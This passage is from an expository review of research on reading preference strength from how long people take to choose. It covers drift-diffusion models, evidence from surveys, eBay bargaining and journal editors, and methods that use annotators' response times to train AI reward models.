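These are correlations across small groups, with 19 to 26 people in the first column and 29 to 39 in the others. The crude method beat the drift-diffusion model in all four rows. It works because people rarely take long over a choice unless they are close to indifferent. But it needs questions that cover a wide range of preferences, because it cannot give an estimate more extreme than the questions.

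Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same pair of gambles twice, their first choice took a median of 2.36 seconds if they later changed their minds and 1.4 seconds if they didn't. For delayed payments, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with different methods. In 2009, Christopher Chabris and colleagues used response times to estimate the patience of groups, but not of individuals. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite this work and a study of gambles by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani. In both, people responded faster as estimated utility differences grew. In 2018, John Clithero used the drift-diffusion model to better predict food choices that he had not used to fit the model.

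Most of these studies estimate preference strength from choices, usually with the logistic formula behind the Bradley–Terry model, and then check whether response times agree. Agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for an observer who doubts that formula, who would want response times compared with a measure of preference strength that doesn't depend on it.

### Surveys, bargains and journals

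Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, timed the answers of roughly 7,500 people to seven online questions on subjects such as happiness, trust and politics. Each answer led to a follow-up question. For example, someone who answered "rather happy" then had to choose between "very happy" and "moderately happy". If people answer faster when they feel more strongly, those who chose the more extreme follow-up answer should have answered the original question faster. They did in all 28 comparisons, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level.

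The answers to the follow-up questions did not show the effect. People who were slow on the first question were also slow on the second, although someone who is only just "rather happy" should be slow to say so and then quick to choose "moderately happy" over "very happy". Liu and Netzer suggest that people had already made up their minds and did not think again. If so, an observer should measure how long someone takes to form a judgement, not how long she takes to report it later.

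The pattern also appears in much slower decisions. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, analysed about a million bargaining exchanges on eBay, where buyers can offer less than the list price and sellers have 48 hours to respond. As offers rose from 20% to 100% of the list price, the median time to accept fell from 2 to 0.8 hours. As offers rose from almost nothing to 70%, the median time to reject rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours.

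Sellers of unusual goods might both attract low offers and respond slowly, so the researchers also made 3,586 offers of their own and varied their size at random. The effect on acceptances was the same as before. The effect on rejections was about as large as before, but with only 644 rejections it was not statistically significant.

For offers between 60% and 90% of the list price, slower sellers were less likely to accept. We would expect the opposite if they were waiting for a better offer, because a seller who waits in vain should become more willing to accept. Only 0.13% of acceptances came in the last hour before the deadline.

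In *Understanding Expert Choices Using Decision Time* (2024), Card, DellaVigna and colleagues studied more than 15,000 papers that four economics journals had sent to referees. They used the first two referees' reports to predict each paper's chance of being invited to revise. When both referees recommended rejection, the chance was about 1.5%, and editors waited for a third report 60% of the time. When the chance was about 45%, they waited 95% of the time.

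Card and colleagues used citations as an independent, though imperfect, measure of quality. Among rejected papers, those whose decisions took 100 days longer later received roughly 38% more citations, after adjusting for field, authors and other characteristics, so the slow rejections were apparently closer calls. Among papers that received an invitation to revise, slower decisions went with slightly fewer citations, but this difference could be due to chance.

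Editors who take longer also gather more information, but Card and colleagues estimate that long delays added little, so speed mostly reflected how clear the case was at the start. If the extra information had been valuable enough, the papers that editors accepted after a long delay would have been the best ones. Other experts may learn more by taking longer.

### What one response time can tell an observer

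Individual response times can be almost useless for measuring preference strength even when the trend across thousands of people is clear. In Liu and Netzer's survey, people who later gave the more extreme answer were about 0.8 seconds faster on average. This difference and the differences between questions together explained less than 0.5% of the variation in response times. Adjusting for each person's overall speed and for a few very long times raised this to only 7%.

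The eBay data show a similar gap. Cotet and colleagues looked separately at 1,127 sellers with at least 50 decisions each. Of these sellers, 69% tended to accept better offers faster, but only 53% tended to reject better offers more slowly. An observer interpreting one seller's slow rejection could not assume that the seller followed the average pattern.

The longer sellers took to reject a buyer's first offer, the more likely they were to accept the second, even after accounting for the size of that second offer. The chance of acceptance rose from about 33% to about 42%. This difference could help someone who makes thousands of offers, but it would rarely change what a single buyer should do.

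The laboratory correlations are much higher, partly because the experimenters removed many distractions. Participants sat in one place, answered short questions in a standard format, and often took only 1 to 3 seconds. An annotator who compares two long chatbot answers at home works in conditions closer to those of the survey or eBay.

### How people interpret each other's hesitation

People use the speed of a choice to judge each other's preferences. If a friend immediately chooses a film over a hike, but hesitates before choosing it over a museum, she probably likes museums more than hiking. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) found in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* that participants reason this way. Participants inferred stronger preferences from quicker choices, and used these inferences to predict the other person's choices between options that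 person had not compared. They also took account of whether the person was being cautious or careless. Their answers resembled those of an ideal observer who assumes that choices follow the drift-diffusion model.

Gates and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to guess an unknown fact from a private clue and other players' public guesses. Those who could also see how long the others took to guess were less likely to copy their mistakes.

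On eBay, however, Cotet and colleagues found that buyers were less likely to make a second offer after a slow rejection, even though a slow rejection suggests that the first offer was nearly good enough and should encourage them to offer a little more. They checked whether buyers had gone to other sellers, paid the list price to avoid further delay, or lost interest in an impulse purchase, but found no clear support for any of these explanations. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, also found, in millions of eBay negotiations, that the longer one side delays, the less likely the other is to make a counteroffer.

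### Caution and time pressure

Someone with a lower decision boundary, who demands less evidence before choosing, answers faster at every preference strength. Cotet and colleagues estimated lower boundaries for more experienced sellers, who may have too many offers to think about each one for long. A person's boundary can also fall during a session. An annotator whose boundary falls from 1 to 0.7 takes about half as long to choose between two answers she likes equally, and an observer could mistake her speed for a sign that she prefers one.

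Repeated choices would reveal the change. If she makes each choice only once, the best protection is presenting the pairs in random order and adjusting for when each one came in the session. Konovalov and Krajbich left one gambling experiment out of their analysis that used only response times, because each new question in it was chosen to be close to the person's indifference point. Later questions were harder, which should slow people down, while practice was speeding them up.

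Deadlines cause a different problem, because they cut off the slow decisions that are most informative. With a boundary of 1, 20% of decisions take longer than 1.5 seconds when someone has no preference, but only 1.4% do when the utility difference is 2. A deadline of 1.5 seconds would hide this contrast. Looser deadlines seem to do less damage, since Konovalov and Krajbich found the link between speed and preference with limits of 3 and 10 seconds as well as with none. Deadlines can also help the people choosing. Gates and colleagues cite experiments in which participants with a fixed total time earned more when a cutoff stopped them from spending long on choices that hardly mattered.

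### Individual pace

Liu and Netzer divided each response time by the person's time on the baseline question about marital status to correct for individual pace, and then took logarithms. With these adjustments, 25 of their 28 comparisons were significant at the 1% level, compared with 7 without them. Some of the improvement may come from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of very long times.

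Even after this correction, most of the effect came from differences between people. Across the whole sample, more extreme answers took about 36% less time, but within each person's own answers, the difference was only about 10%. Some people may feel strongly about everything and so answer quickly throughout, while others may click quickly on whatever comes first and choose extreme answers out of habit.

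Some evidence suggests that some participants clicked carelessly. About 40% of the data came from participants with suspiciously similar internet addresses. Without them, the overall difference fell from 36% to 26%, while the difference within individuals rose slightly, from 10% to 12%. The small difference within individuals therefore looks more trustworthy than the overall one.

The drift-diffusion model can give each person her own boundary and non-decision time, but this requires more data. When Konovalov and Krajbich fitted the model to each person separately, the correlations rose in three of the four cases, for example from 0.52 to 0.74 for dislike of having more than the other person. For dislike of having less, where each person had made only 48 choices, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.09. They also excluded 16 of the 39 people in the study of delayed payments because the estimates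 reached the limits of the allowed range. Some of the apparent improvement may come from leaving out the people whose behaviour was hardest to fit.

### Reading time and complexity

Some choices are quick because the options are easy to compare. In an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, a person chooses between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. She takes the extra dollar at once, and would every time. She may need much longer to choose between Paris and Rome. An observer who judged the strength of her preferences by her speed would conclude she cares more about the dollar than about which city she visits.

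Combining response times with choice frequencies does not help, because choice frequencies lead to the same mistake. In the drift-diffusion model, both measures depend on the utility difference relative to the noise, and there is almost no noise when one option is the other plus a dollar. The observer needs to know in advance that this comparison is unusually simple.

People can also choose quickly when a problem is difficult. Benkert and colleagues cite work by Gonçalves (2024) on people who notice how complex a problem is before they start and adjust their effort. Someone choosing between two forty-page insurance contracts, for example, may decide they aren't worth reading and pick one immediately. Response times may therefore rise and then fall as problems get harder. An observer could detect such guesses by asking again later, because someone who guessed should often change her answer,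 unlike someone with a strong preference.

Reading time is easier to handle. A researcher can show both answers first and start the clock only when the annotator asks for the buttons to choose between them, although the annotator may already have decided by then. The researcher can also compare only texts of similar length and difficulty. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that ranks comparisons by response time only within a group, such as one annotator's answers or texts of similar complexity. The method assumes that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within each group, but not across groups. They tested this use of response times on simulated data in which each group had its own speed.

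### A lean towards one option

A person may favour the left-hand answer before reading either one. Suppose an annotator has no real preference and a boundary of 1, but her evidence starts at 0.5 in favour of the left. She picks the left-hand answer 75% of the time, taking 0.58 seconds on average, and the right-hand one 25% of the time, taking 1.25 seconds. An observer who assumed she started from zero would infer a utility difference of about 0.6 in favour of whichever answer was on the left.

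Showing each answer on the left in half of the trials solves this problem, since neither answer then benefits from her habit. A lean towards a kind of option, such as the safe one or the status quo, is harder to remove. Cotet and colleagues modelled 512 eBay sellers and found an initial lean towards rejection in 123 of them and towards acceptance in 17.

A lean toward one option shows up in the response times. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, someone who starts from zero is equally fast whichever option she chooses in a given pair. If she is consistently faster when she picks the safe option, she may have started closer to it. With enough repeated choices, an observer can estimate the starting point along with the other quantities.

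### Does fast mean intuitive?

Some psychologists instead take a fast choice to reveal a person's first impulse, because they distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow deliberation. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly gave more money to a common pool, and argued that cooperation is intuitive.

The same result could arise if most people preferred to cooperate, because cooperating would then be the easy choice. In 2015, Krajbich, Björn Bartling and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the payoffs to make the selfish option more or less attractive. They could reproduce, remove or reverse the link between speed and generosity. If generosity were always the first impulse, generous choices should have stayed relatively fast.

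Fast choices can also be mistakes. In 2018, María Recalde, Arno Riedl and Lise Vesterlund used games in which some contributions were clearly errors, and found that fast players made more of these errors. Fast players looked generous when the best contribution was low and selfish when it was high, because careless answers were spread across the whole range of possible contributions.

These experiments make it hard to use speed alone as evidence of intuition, but they don't prove that hesitation always means indifference. Konovalov and Krajbich accept that people sometimes reason through a problem step by step, and a slow answer may then be well founded. Experimenters can distinguish between explanations for a choice's speed by changing what each option is worth. If people still choose an option quickly after it becomes less attractive, habit or an initial lean toward it is the more likely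 cause.

### Good options and wandering attention

People also decide faster when both options are good, by about 9% in the learning experiment by Fontanesi and colleagues. That is about as large as the within-person effect in Liu and Netzer's survey, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Judging by speed, an annotator could easily seem to have stronger preferences between two excellent answers than between two poor ones. Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing pairs of similar overall quality, or by asking for a separate rating of each pair's quality and adjusting for it.

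Inattention can make response times too long or too short. Someone who answers the door in the middle of a comparison looks undecided, and someone who clicks without reading seems to have a strong preference. The method that uses the slowest tenth of choices is especially vulnerable to interruptions. It worked in supervised laboratories, but when annotators work at home, their slowest response times may mostly be due to breaks.

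The usual remedies are to include attention checks, discard implausibly fast responses, and use medians or logarithms so that long pauses count for less. Cotet and colleagues excluded responses under 10 seconds and offers that expired, and modelled delays due to sleep and work. Researchers can also estimate lapses as part of the decision model, as Bian and colleagues did.

### People who know someone is timing them

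If response times reveal preferences, people may want to disguise them. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) studied this in two-stage bargaining experiments in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*. Buyers were slower to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up more, so an attentive seller could infer that a slightly better price might succeed. According to the University of Birmingham's *Taking time to seal a deal reveals insights into online buyers*, buyers rejected offers faster when they knew the other side could see their response times. Under other conditions, participants did not behave strategically.

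People can also slow down on purpose. In *Taking time to seal a deal reveals insights into online buyers*, Konovalov mentions poker players who don't want to alarm an opponent by acting too quickly on a strong hand. An employer can keep the timing of a decision from revealing anything by announcing in advance when it will come.

An annotator usually has less reason than a buyer to hide her preferences. But she may rush to give her opinion extra weight if she learns that fast answers count for more, and being paid a fixed amount per comparison also gives her a reason to hurry. Paying her for her time instead would help with the pay incentive. Keeping the timing secret would help stop her from rushing to gain influence, but it raises a privacy concern. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that even the time someone spends in a voting booth could expose her if she lives in a place where most voters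 have no reason to hesitate because nearly everyone supports the same candidate.

### When normalising is enough

Dividing by a baseline works if a person's pace multiplies all her response times by the same factor, but not if reading adds a fixed amount. Suppose two annotators each take 0.5 seconds to decide when their preference is strong and 1 second when it is weak, but one reads the texts in 2 seconds and the other in 6. The first takes 20% longer when her preference is weak (3 seconds instead of 2.5), and the second only 8% longer (7 instead of 6.5). Dividing by any baseline leaves these percentages unchanged, so the observer has to subtract the reading time first.

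Dividing by a person's own average response time also removes the effect of her average preference strength along with her pace, so someone who feels strongly about everything looks the same as someone who hardly cares. This is harmless for ranking one person's preferences, but it makes it impossible to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Using a neutral question as the baseline preserves that difference, provided that both people find it equally easy. It would be better to average several such questions, because with only one, a single distraction would distort all the person's adjusted times.

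Neither correction accounts for influences on speed that vary from one comparison to the next, such as complexity, the quality of both options, or momentary distraction. Grouping similar comparisons can help with the first two. But finer groups contain fewer comparisons, and Kaufmann and colleagues prove that with only one comparison per group, their method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so response times contribute nothing.

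Normalising by person is therefore enough to rank one person's preferences within one session, provided the items are similar in length and difficulty and appear on random sides. Comparing preferences between people also requires a good baseline and the assumption that people would be equally fast at the same preference strength.

### Can the drift-diffusion model fail a test?

Data can contradict the drift-diffusion model if its assumptions are specific enough. Once an observer has calculated the drift and the boundary by the method of Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, nothing is left to adjust, so the model predicts exactly how often each decision time should occur. If the recorded times differ from this prediction by more than chance allows, no boundary of any shape can make the model fit, provided that the drift is the same on every occasion.

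The simplest version of the model has trouble explaining some of the data. It assumes a fixed drift, a constant boundary and no initial lean, so slow choices between the same two options should be as reliable as fast ones. Konovalov and Krajbich found that slow choices were less consistent with the person's other choices, even after allowing for the estimated utility difference. Those estimates are imperfect, so the slow choices may have been harder than estimated. The drift may also vary from one occasion to the next, or the person may start with a lean. Adding either possibility makes the model more realistic but harder to refute.

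In 2014, Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov proved that if the drift can vary between occasions in any way, the model can fit every possible pattern of choices and response times. The reason is easiest to see without the noise within each decision. The evidence then rises in a straight line and reaches the boundary after $a/v$ seconds, where $v$ is the drift on that occasion. If someone picks A after 2 seconds on 10% of occasions, the model can reproduce this with a drift of $a/2$ on 10% of occasions. Doing the same for every recorded time gives a perfect fit. They concluded that the model's predictions come from technical assumptions about how the drift varies, such as a normal distribution, rather than from the idea of accumulating evidence.

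Philip Smith, Ratcliff and Gail McKoon replied that a model without noise inside each decision is no longer a diffusion model. This noise produces most of the variation in response times in the standard version, and variation in the drift has a limited role. Andrew Heathcote, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Scott Brown added that any model becomes impossible to refute if its parameters can have arbitrary distributions, which is why nobody uses models in that form.

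The replies successfully defend the models that psychologists actually fit. But Jones and Dzhafarov's point still matters for measuring preferences, because no one knows how preferences vary from one occasion to the next. For a single pair of options, Jones and Dzhafarov's noiseless construction is a case of the model in *Time Will Tell*, with a chronometric function of $a/|v|$. The model's flexibility isn't a problem for Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, because they accept a conclusion only if it holds in every version of their model that fits the data, and don't treat a good fit itself as evidence.

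An observer who wants exact utility differences needs stronger assumptions and should test them on new choices. The predictions for food choices are evidence of this kind, as is the match Berlinghieri and colleagues found between inferred utilities and actual payoffs.

The eBay model is harder to judge. Card and colleagues quote Ratcliff and McKoon's warning that the drift-diffusion model should apply only to decisions with average response times below about 1.5 seconds. Cotet and colleagues applied the model to decisions that took hours by letting the non-decision time depend on the time of day and, in some versions, on the offer, since sellers who struggle to decide may be interrupted more. This fits the data reasonably well, but a slow response to a middling offer can then come from either a weak preference or a longer interruption. For every seller, the best-fitting version let the offer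 affect the drift. That is weak support for the model's account of speed, because sellers accept high offers more often, and in these models only the drift can make them do so.

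## How much do response times improve learned reward models?

In simulations, response times can make a learned reward model much more accurate, especially when people feel strongly about the options. The evidence from real human response times is weaker. In one experiment on delayed payments, adding response times cut the share of wrongly predicted choices from 7.5% to 6.3%. In a test on comparisons of chatbot answers, real response times worked no better than random ones.

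A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, and annotators have usually compared each training pair only once. The formulas for a single pair require averages over many repeated comparisons, so a learning method has to share information between pairs instead.

### Regression on features

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Shen Li and colleagues describe each option by a list of features and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of them. For chatbot answers, the features might be the number of correct facts and the friendliness of the tone. If $x$ is the list of feature differences between two options and $\theta$ is the list of weights, the utility difference is $x \cdot \theta$. In the drift-diffusion model, the mean choice divided by the mean decision time equals the utility difference divided by the boundary, so

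$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = x \cdot \frac{\theta}{a}.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the features, so a linear regression of the ratio on the feature differences estimates $\theta/a$. Suppose an annotator's ratio is 2 for two answers that differ by one correct fact, and 1 for two answers that differ by one point of friendliness. The regression gives weights of 2 and 1, so it predicts a ratio of 3 for an answer that has both advantages over another, even if she never made that comparison. The observer can rank the options without knowing the boundary, because the boundary rescales all the weights by the same factor.

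The usual method, logistic regression, estimates $2a\theta$ from the choices alone. Li and colleagues compare how much each pair contributes to this estimate and to the one that also uses decision times. In logistic regression, a pair's weight is the information in one choice, which is close to zero when the preference is strong. When decision times are included, their theorem guarantees every pair a weight equal to the shortest mean decision time of any pair in the data.

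With a boundary of 1 and two pairs whose differences are 0.5 and 4, choices alone give weights of 0.79 and 0.0013. With response times, both pairs have a guaranteed weight of 0.25, which is far more than choices alone give for the strong preference but less than they give for the weak one. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that response times make the estimate worse for weak preferences. In simulations, response times added little for weak preferences but did no harm.

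The simulations also show that choices become less useful as preferences grow stronger. In each run, the learner had 50 questions to identify the best option. As the researchers strengthened all the preferences, the method that used only choices did better at first, because the best option stood out more, and then worse, because the choices became nearly unanimous. The method that used response times kept its advantage.

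### Finding the best option before time runs out

A shop or an assistant may have only a few minutes of a person's attention. Li and colleagues therefore give the learner a budget in seconds instead of a number of questions. The learner divides the budget into phases. In each phase it

1. chooses how often to ask about each pair, so as to compare the remaining options as precisely as possible;
2. asks questions until the time for that phase runs out;
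3. estimates the weights from the answers;
4. drops the options with the lowest estimated utility.

It repeats this until one option is left.

A learner that sees only choices learns more from close pairs, because the answers vary enough to be informative. But it can't identify those pairs in advance, and people take longer to choose between close options. With a boundary of 1, a person takes an average of 1 second to decide when she is indifferent and 0.25 seconds when the difference between the options is 4.

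Times largely remove this dilemma. Because a choice and its decision time together carry information in proportion to the mean length of the decision, one second of deliberation is equally informative about any pair. Without the times, a second of deliberation about a pair with a difference of 4 is worth nearly 200 times less than a second about a near tie. (Reading time changes this calculation somewhat, since four quick questions require four times as much reading as one slow question.)

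Li and colleagues tested the search on three existing datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant's data and used it to simulate that participant's answers to the learner's questions. The learner that used response times picked the wrong option less often in all three datasets. Because the answers were simulated, these results show how much time a learner could save if people behaved like the fitted model.

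The learner did about as well without subtracting the non-decision time from the response time. A constant non-decision time makes strong preferences look weaker than they are, but a larger difference still gives a larger ratio, so it interferes less with finding the best option than with measuring preference strength. Reading times that differ between pairs could cause more trouble. Li and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable when online participants' attention wanders, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out those responses.

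### When annotators see each pair once

The regression needs several answers to each pair because it divides the average choice by the average decision time, which is not the same as averaging the ratios from individual decisions. If an observer had only one answer per pair and divided each choice by its own decision time, then with a boundary of 1 the ratios would average 1.7 when the true difference is 1, and 5.0 when it is 4. The stronger preference would seem about three times as strong as the weaker one, when it is four times as strong. The averages are too high because some decisions are very fast by chance, and dividing by a very short time gives a very large ratio.

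Sawarni and colleagues designed a method for data in which each pair may appear only once. It can train a neural network as the reward model, and it does not need to choose the questions. They set the boundary to 1, so the mean choice for a pair equals the reward difference $r(x)$ multiplied by the mean decision time. An obvious approach is to predict the mean time $\hat t(x)$ from the features of the pair, and then train the reward model to minimise

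$$\big(c - r(x)\,\hat t(x)\big)^2.$$

Any error in the predicted time directly biases the learned reward. If the true reward difference is 2 and the predicted time is 20% too long, the model learns a difference of $2/1.2 = 1.67$, however much data it has. Mean times are also hard to predict, because their dependence on the reward is strongly nonlinear even when the reward is a weighted sum.

Their solution uses a rough first estimate of the reward, $\tilde r(x)$, which can come from ordinary training on choices. The new loss is

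$$\big(c - (t - \hat t(x))\,\tilde r(x) - r(x)\,\hat t(x)\big)^2,$$

where $t$ is the recorded decision time. The extra term corrects for the gap between the recorded and the predicted time. If the true difference is $r^*$ and the true mean time is $t^*$, the reward that minimises this loss for a given pair has an error of

$$\big(\tilde r - r^*\big)\,\frac{\hat t - t^*}{\hat t}.$$

The two errors multiply. If the predicted time is again 20% too long and the first estimate of the reward is 1.8 instead of 2, the error in the learned reward is $-0.2 \times 0.167 = -0.03$, so the learned reward is 1.97. If either guess is exactly right, this error disappears. Statisticians call such a loss Neyman-orthogonal because a small error in either auxiliary guess has no first-order effect on the final estimate.

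The auxiliary estimates can therefore be fairly crude. With 10,000 comparisons, the unavoidable sampling error is about 1 in 100. If the time estimate and the first reward estimate are each off by about 1 in 10, their combined error is also about 1 in 100. Sawarni and colleagues prove that if the auxiliary errors shrink slightly faster than this as the data grow, then in the long run the final estimate is as precise as if the mean times had been known from the start.

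### How fast the error grows

Sawarni and colleagues also explain why methods that use only choices struggle when rewards are large. How informative a choice is depends on how often the person picks the worse option, and this probability falls exponentially as the difference in reward, $\Delta u$, grows. The mean decision time falls only in proportion to $1/\Delta u$. The variance of an estimate from choices alone can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of an estimate that also uses decision times grows roughly linearly.

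This comparison applies to each pair separately. The total error also depends on which pairs are in the data, and a few near ties make estimates from choices much more accurate. The table shows standard errors from large-sample formulas for 100 comparisons with a single feature and a boundary of 1. In the first two rows, the options in every pair differ by 1 in that feature. In the last two, the differences are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

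| Feature differences | True weight | Standard error from choices | Standard error from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.20 |
| Always 1 | 8 | About 150 | 0.28 |
| Spread evenly | 4 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Spread evenly | 8 | 2.5 | 0.40 |

Doubling the weight makes the choices useless when every preference is strong, but only makes the error from choices about 2.8 times as large when some pairs are close. Response times still give a much better estimate then, but their advantage is no longer exponential. Near ties are common in real annotation. In MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers that Kaufmann and colleagues used, annotators judged about 26% of the comparisons to be ties.

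Sawarni and colleagues tested their orthogonal loss only on simulated choices and response times. It did best both when rewards were linear and when the true reward was a random neural network. With linear rewards, the standard method's error rose quickly as the rewards grew.

Their most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 comparisons between images that AI systems generated from text prompts. The prompts and images were real, but the choices were simulated. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, PickScore, as the true rewards, and used the drift-diffusion model to generate a choice and a response time for each pair. Training with the orthogonal loss recovered the scores more accurately than training with the standard loss, and the resulting model picked better images in 10,000 new comparisons. Since the simulated annotators followed exactly the model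 that the loss assumes, the test shows that the method can cope with complex images and a neural network, but not that the time people take to choose between two images contains the necessary information.

### A loss that needs no predicted times

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, by Echenique and colleagues, avoids the need to predict mean times. Let $g(x)$ be the model's prediction of the ratio of mean choice to mean time. For each comparison, the loss is

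$$\frac{t}{2}\,g(x)^2 - c\,g(x).$$

For a single decision, this is smallest at $g = c/t$. Over many decisions, it is smallest when $g$ is the average $c$ divided by the average $t$, which avoids the bias from averaging each decision's $c/t$.

Training moves the prediction in proportion to $c - t\,g(x)$. Suppose the model predicts a ratio of 2 in favour of answer A. If the annotator picks A after 0.5 seconds, this quantity is $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$, and the prediction doesn't change. If she picks A after 0.1 seconds, it is 0.8, so the predicted ratio rises. If she picks A after 2 seconds, it is −3, so the predicted ratio falls, even though she made the choice the model predicted.

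The method's main assumption is that some function the model can learn gives the true ratio for every pair. It does not require the distribution of response times to be known. If the assumption is false, the method finds the closest available fit, giving more weight to pairs that people take longer to decide. For the basic drift-diffusion model, the loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood, so no standard method can be more precise in large samples. The method also works unchanged if the starting point of the evidence varies randomly around zero, which makes maximum likelihood intractable.

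Echenique and colleagues prove that if utility is a weighted sum of features and people follow the drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary, the expected squared error in the predicted drift has an upper bound proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The bound holds after a single pass through the data. It holds even if the pairs hardly vary in some features, because it applies to the error in the predicted drift, not in the individual weights.

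Logistic regression on choices alone can also reach a rate of $1/n$, but the constant can be huge when choices are nearly unanimous. Response times mainly reduce this constant. For neural networks and other complex models, Echenique and colleagues prove a slower rate of about $\log(n)/\sqrt{n}$. This rate applies to the loss itself and assumes that training comes close to the best fit.

The three methods differ mainly in how they weight the pairs. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is one feature with a true weight of 1, the boundary is 1, and an annotator makes 50 comparisons of a pair with a difference of 1 and 50 of a pair with a difference of 4. The large-sample formulas give these standard errors:

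| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on choices | 0.213 |
| Orthogonal loss of Sawarni and colleagues | 0.074 |
| Regression of Li and colleagues | 0.067 |
| Loss of Echenique and colleagues | 0.065 |

Each of the three methods cuts the error by about two thirds, and the choice between them hardly matters if the drift-diffusion model is true. However, the regression needs the repeated comparisons, and the orthogonal loss needs its two auxiliary guesses.

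### A test with human times

Echenique and colleagues applied their method to an existing experiment that recorded the choices and response times of 100 people deciding between a sum of money now and 10 dollars later. Each person made about 141 choices. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's first 100 choices and used it to predict the rest.

The model that used response times predicted 6.3% of the new choices wrongly, compared with 7.5% for the same model without them. Using the times prevented about one error in six. The improvement is real but small, about half a choice per person out of 40. A race model, tested only in a simple version with two of its parameters fixed at zero, was wrong 12.2% of the time.

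The experiment may understate how much response times help in other applications. Each person answered 100 questions about just two features, money and delay, so the choices alone already revealed most of their preferences. A reward model for text has thousands of features and may have only a few answers from each annotator. But the participants made short, similar decisions in an experiment, which makes response times unusually easy to interpret.

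Adding response times also raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of participants, making them appear more patient. The true discount factors are unknown, but the better predictions with response times are some evidence for the estimates made with them.

Echenique and colleagues also predicted how long each new choice would take. About 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, whereas only about 80% should if the drift-diffusion model were right. They describe the predictions as quite accurate, but people's times seem to have varied less than the model predicted. Miletić and colleagues found the same problem in their learning experiment. The model can therefore improve predictions of choices even though it describes the times imperfectly.

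### Adapting to a new person

A company may want a reward model that adjusts to a new user after a few examples, without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, that predicts a person's next choice from their earlier comparisons. The paper proves that a simple one-layer version given only choices keeps making errors for some people, even with unlimited examples.

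The network summarises the examples by multiplying each choice by the feature differences and averaging the results. Suppose every pair differs by 1 in a single feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average is 0.46 for a person with a weight of 1 and 0.76 for a person with a weight of 2, which is only 1.65 times as large. The network multiplies the average by a fixed number to estimate the weight, so it cannot estimate both people's weights correctly.

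The paper proves that response times remove this obstacle, and reports better results on simulated data and real human decisions. But the obstacle comes from the network, not the choices, because logistic regression would recover both weights exactly from the same unlimited choices. A deeper network might learn to do something similar, so the theorem does not show that response times are necessary for adapting to new people.

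### Ranking comparisons by speed

The methods based on the drift-diffusion model use the exact length of each response, so a single interruption can distort their results. If the model of Echenique and colleagues predicts a ratio of 2 and the annotator spends 100 seconds answering the door before choosing, that answer pulls the prediction down about 65 times as strongly as a 2-second answer would. Sawarni and colleagues limit this distortion by capping long times in part of their analysis.

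Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of response times within each group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. It trains the reward model so that faster comparisons in a group tend to have larger reward differences.

For each comparison, let $s$ be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. If a group has $k$ comparisons with differences $s_1, \dots, s_k$, from fastest to slowest, training maximises

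$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{s_l}}.$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats the ranking as a series of picks, where the remaining comparison with the largest difference is the most likely to come next. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero, which is always ranked last. Ranking it last pushes every $s$ above zero, so the model also learns which answer the annotator preferred.

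Suppose the reward model gives a difference of 1.7 to an annotator's fast choice and 0.5 to her slow one. The formula gives this ranking a probability of 42%. If the two differences were swapped, the same ranking would have a probability of 17%. Bradley–Terry training would not distinguish the two cases, because it multiplies the probabilities of the two choices.

The method assumes only that stronger preferences go with faster choices within each group, whether the difference is a tenth of a second or ten seconds. An interruption still moves a comparison to the bottom of its ranking, but a 100-second pause does no more harm than a 10-second one.

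Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices and times. They generated these either with the drift-diffusion model or by drawing Bradley–Terry choices and separate random times. Each dataset had 50 comparisons between options with 20 features. The researchers split the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the times in each group by a random factor to imitate fast and slow annotators. The table shows how often the learned rewards predicted new choices correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

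| Method | Drift-diffusion data | Bradley–Terry data |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| ResponseRank | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| ResponseRank with all groups pooled | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| Regression with an assumed link between time and strength | 71.4% | 64.8% |

Depending on the simulation, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the choice-only method to perform equally well. The correlation between true and learned preference strengths also rose, from 0.50 to 0.56 on the drift-diffusion data and from 0.53 to 0.68 on the Bradley–Terry data.

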